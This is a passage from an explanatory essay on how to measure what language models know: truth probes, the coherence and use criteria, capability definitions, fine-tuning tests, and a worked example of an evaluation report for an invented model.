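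To be coherent, a representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, mark a paraphrase as true, and also work on "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers did badly by this standard. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts in their earlier work, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark fitted some of their directions to statements together with their negations, which should remove the most obvious inconsistency.

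Uniformity requires that one way of decoding truth work across subjects, so a direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would not qualify. The transfer from numbers to Spanish words is encouraging, but Marks and Tegmark also found that the truth direction for statements about cities seemed to differ from the one for their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. They want uniformity mainly because it lets researchers measure beliefs on new subjects, so they would also accept a good theory of where to look for each kind of statement. Ying and colleagues later found that a single probe can separate true from false statements of many kinds when its training covers all of them, which makes the standard look easier to meet.

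The last standard, use, requires the model to tend to rely on the representation when generating text, as one relies on a belief. Shifting LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states along the truth direction largely reversed its TRUE and FALSE labels, so the representation meets this standard for prompts that ask whether a statement is true.

Ordinary behaviour is harder to test, because the behaviour a belief produces depends on the model's goal. A model trying to inform and a model trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a kind of test that might work, in which a model has to choose what to take out in the rain while researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the belief.

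The requirement that a model use what it represents is hard to apply to hidden knowledge. In these cases the probe is right and the output is wrong, so the representation did not determine the output. A single failure is compatible with belief, since the requirement is only that the representation tends to guide outputs, and people misspeak too. But if the outputs were wrong across a whole class of questions, and changing the representation never affected them, calling the representation a belief about those questions would explain none of the model's behavior.

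### When does a model have a capability?

Philosophers have also asked what it takes for a model to be able to do something, which avoids the question of belief. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying in their sense doesn't require intention, only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task.

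They use this condition to exclude lucky successes. Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct but is no evidence that it can add. To check, the evaluator changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", which shouldn't. A model that is only following the instruction fails the first check because it still answers 57.

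Qwen3-0.6B also fails it on the logic task, because the model answered YES whether or not the conclusion was valid, so on this account its 50% score doesn't show that it can't judge arguments. With four examples in the prompt, its answers do vary and about 81% are right, though whether that is reliable enough is a judgement call.

A test that uses a fitted threshold also seems fair. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that turns tokens into logits, and treat everything around that function, including the prompt and the method of choosing an answer, as background conditions. A probe on a middle layer, however, bypasses the function's output. They allow a definition of success to refer to internal states, so a researcher could test whether a model can represent validity, but this would be a different capability from answering questions about validity.

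*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which averages performance over a range of questions and prompts and requires the average to stay well above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. The two definitions can easily give different results for base models. Formatting alone moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks, so a model could pass with one well-chosen prompt and fail on average.

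*The Master Key Hypothesis* also calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This distinction is too strict for factual knowledge. If fine-tuning on history questions enables a model to answer geography questions, the model must already have contained the geographical facts.

### Matching the measurement to the purpose

People who use a model need to know how often its answers are right under the conditions in which they use it. Harding and Sharadin recommend holding constant whatever users can't change and asking questions like the ones users will send. A fitted threshold should then count only if the finished product applies it.

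Someone worried about what a model could reveal needs a different measurement, one that counts rare outputs. Gekhman and colleagues mention the risk that undisclosed knowledge might surface unexpectedly and expose sensitive information. A model that gives a secret in 1% of its replies is a poor source for an honest user, but the secret has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts.

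An upper bound on what the model could reveal would be useful, but a linear probe doesn't provide one. The best score an evaluator has obtained is only a lower bound on what someone else might get. Villuri and colleagues point out that a forced choice between two tokens depends only on the final hidden state, so it can't predict the truth better than the best possible reading of that state. But a linear probe isn't the best possible reading, and the limit applies only if the model answers at once. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote out its reasoning first, it reached 90.2%, slightly above the probe's 89.8%.

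A scientific description of a model should include the probe's accuracy if the probe has passed its controls. Villuri and colleagues recommend publishing this accuracy beside the margin's score and a version of the output corrected for label bias. Any claim that the model uses the information also needs evidence from an intervention.

### Does fine-tuning bring out what a probe found?

If a base model represents facts that it does not express, a modest amount of fine-tuning should be enough to teach it to express them. The fine-tuning questions have to cover different facts from the test questions, or the model may learn the answers from fine-tuning. A model that fails this test might still have the knowledge, because other computations in the network could use the information even if the model cannot easily use it to answer questions.

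There is little evidence on this. The most direct comes from Liu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned GPT2-XL beat the probe on two of three question sets. Fine-tuning may have brought out what the probe had found or taught the model something new. The averages don't show whether the answers that fine-tuning corrected were to the same questions the probe had got right.

General post-training is different, since its purpose isn't to improve performance on one test. The Qwen3 models allow a rough comparison on the logic task. The base 0.6B model had a margin AUC of 0.91 but answered YES nearly every time, and the post-trained version answered YES every time. A forecast of the post-trained model's accuracy based on the base model's AUC would have been much too high. The base 4B model was 91.4% accurate and its post-trained version 92.3%, so a forecast based on the base model's stated answers would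 have been close. Villuri and colleagues conclude that post-training neither creates nor removes the threshold offset, though the prompt formats differed.

Post-training can also make recall worse, as it did for Gemma 3 in Khalil and Mourad's tests. So even a perfect measurement of what a base model knows might poorly predict what an assistant built from it will say. The effects of fine-tuning for a particular task are easier to predict, because an evaluator can try it on a small scale.

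### A report for an invented model

Suppose an evaluator asks a base model 1,000 factual yes-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". A useful report would give five figures separately.

| Measurement | Accuracy | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answer, plain prompt | 52% | Reliability for users who ask plain questions |
| Cut-off fitted on other questions | 68% | Finding how much of the failure is a threshold offset |
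| Four solved examples in the prompt | 71% | Reliability in a product that adds the examples |
| Fine-tuned on other facts | 78% | Forecasting what similar fine-tuning will bring out |
| Linear probe | 82% | Describing what is decodable from the hidden states |

The probe is 30 points more accurate than the stated answer, but moving the cut-off closes 16 points of that gap. The remaining 14 might come from the probe's labels, from information missing from the logits, or from both. A classifier trained on the questions' wording would help separate these two sources.

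If the evaluation is meant to find out what the model could reveal, the evaluator can report that the model's own answers have reached at least 78%. The probe's 82% also matters if outsiders can get the weights, since they could train the same probe. But the probe only judges claims that someone supplies, so outsiders couldn't use it to learn a secret they hadn't already guessed.

Averaging the five figures would give a "knowledge score" of about 70%, which wouldn't help with any of these purposes.

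The report should also compare the answers question by question. The plain prompt got 480 questions wrong. Suppose the probe was right on 360 of these and wrong on 120, and that the fine-tuned model still answers 460 of the other 520 correctly. Two quite different results would then produce the same 78%:

| Errors that fine-tuning corrected | Where the probe was right (360) | Where the probe was wrong (120) |
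|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 290 (81%) | 30 (25%) |
| Second possibility | 240 (67%) | 80 (67%) |

In the first case, the probe's classifications predict well which errors fine-tuning will correct, but in the second they don't predict this at all, even though the probe's overall accuracy is just as high. The first case would be fairly good evidence that the probe had found knowledge the model could learn to express. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the probe and the fine-tuned model could have learned the same shortcut from their labels. Training them on different subjects would make this less likely.

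### What outside evaluators can measure

An evaluator who receives only text can measure the accuracy of a model's stated answers and its accuracy when the prompt includes solved examples. Fitting a threshold is easiest with token probabilities. Probing requires the hidden states, which an evaluator can usually get only with the weights or the developer's help.

Evaluators can lose access to probabilities, as they did in 2023 when OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token log-probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. How much an evaluator loses without access to hidden states depends on the model and the task. Villuri and colleagues found that log-probabilities recovered nearly all the information that a hidden-state probe could on their logic task. But on the base models that Yan and colleagues tested, the probe performed far better than the output scores they tried.

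Without log-probabilities, an evaluator could sometimes estimate the margin by asking the same question many times. The cut-off that Villuri and colleagues fitted for Qwen3-0.6B was a margin of 2.93. If the model samples only between YES and NO in proportion to their probabilities, this margin produces a NO about 5% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.93}}\approx0.05$$

An evaluator could ask about each conclusion 400 times and count it as rejected if the model answered NO more than 20 times, even though it would nearly always answer YES. Borderline cases would be noisy, since at a true NO rate of 5% the count has a standard deviation of about 4. The method also becomes impractical when the offset is large, because at a margin of 10, NO would appear only about once in 22,000 replies.
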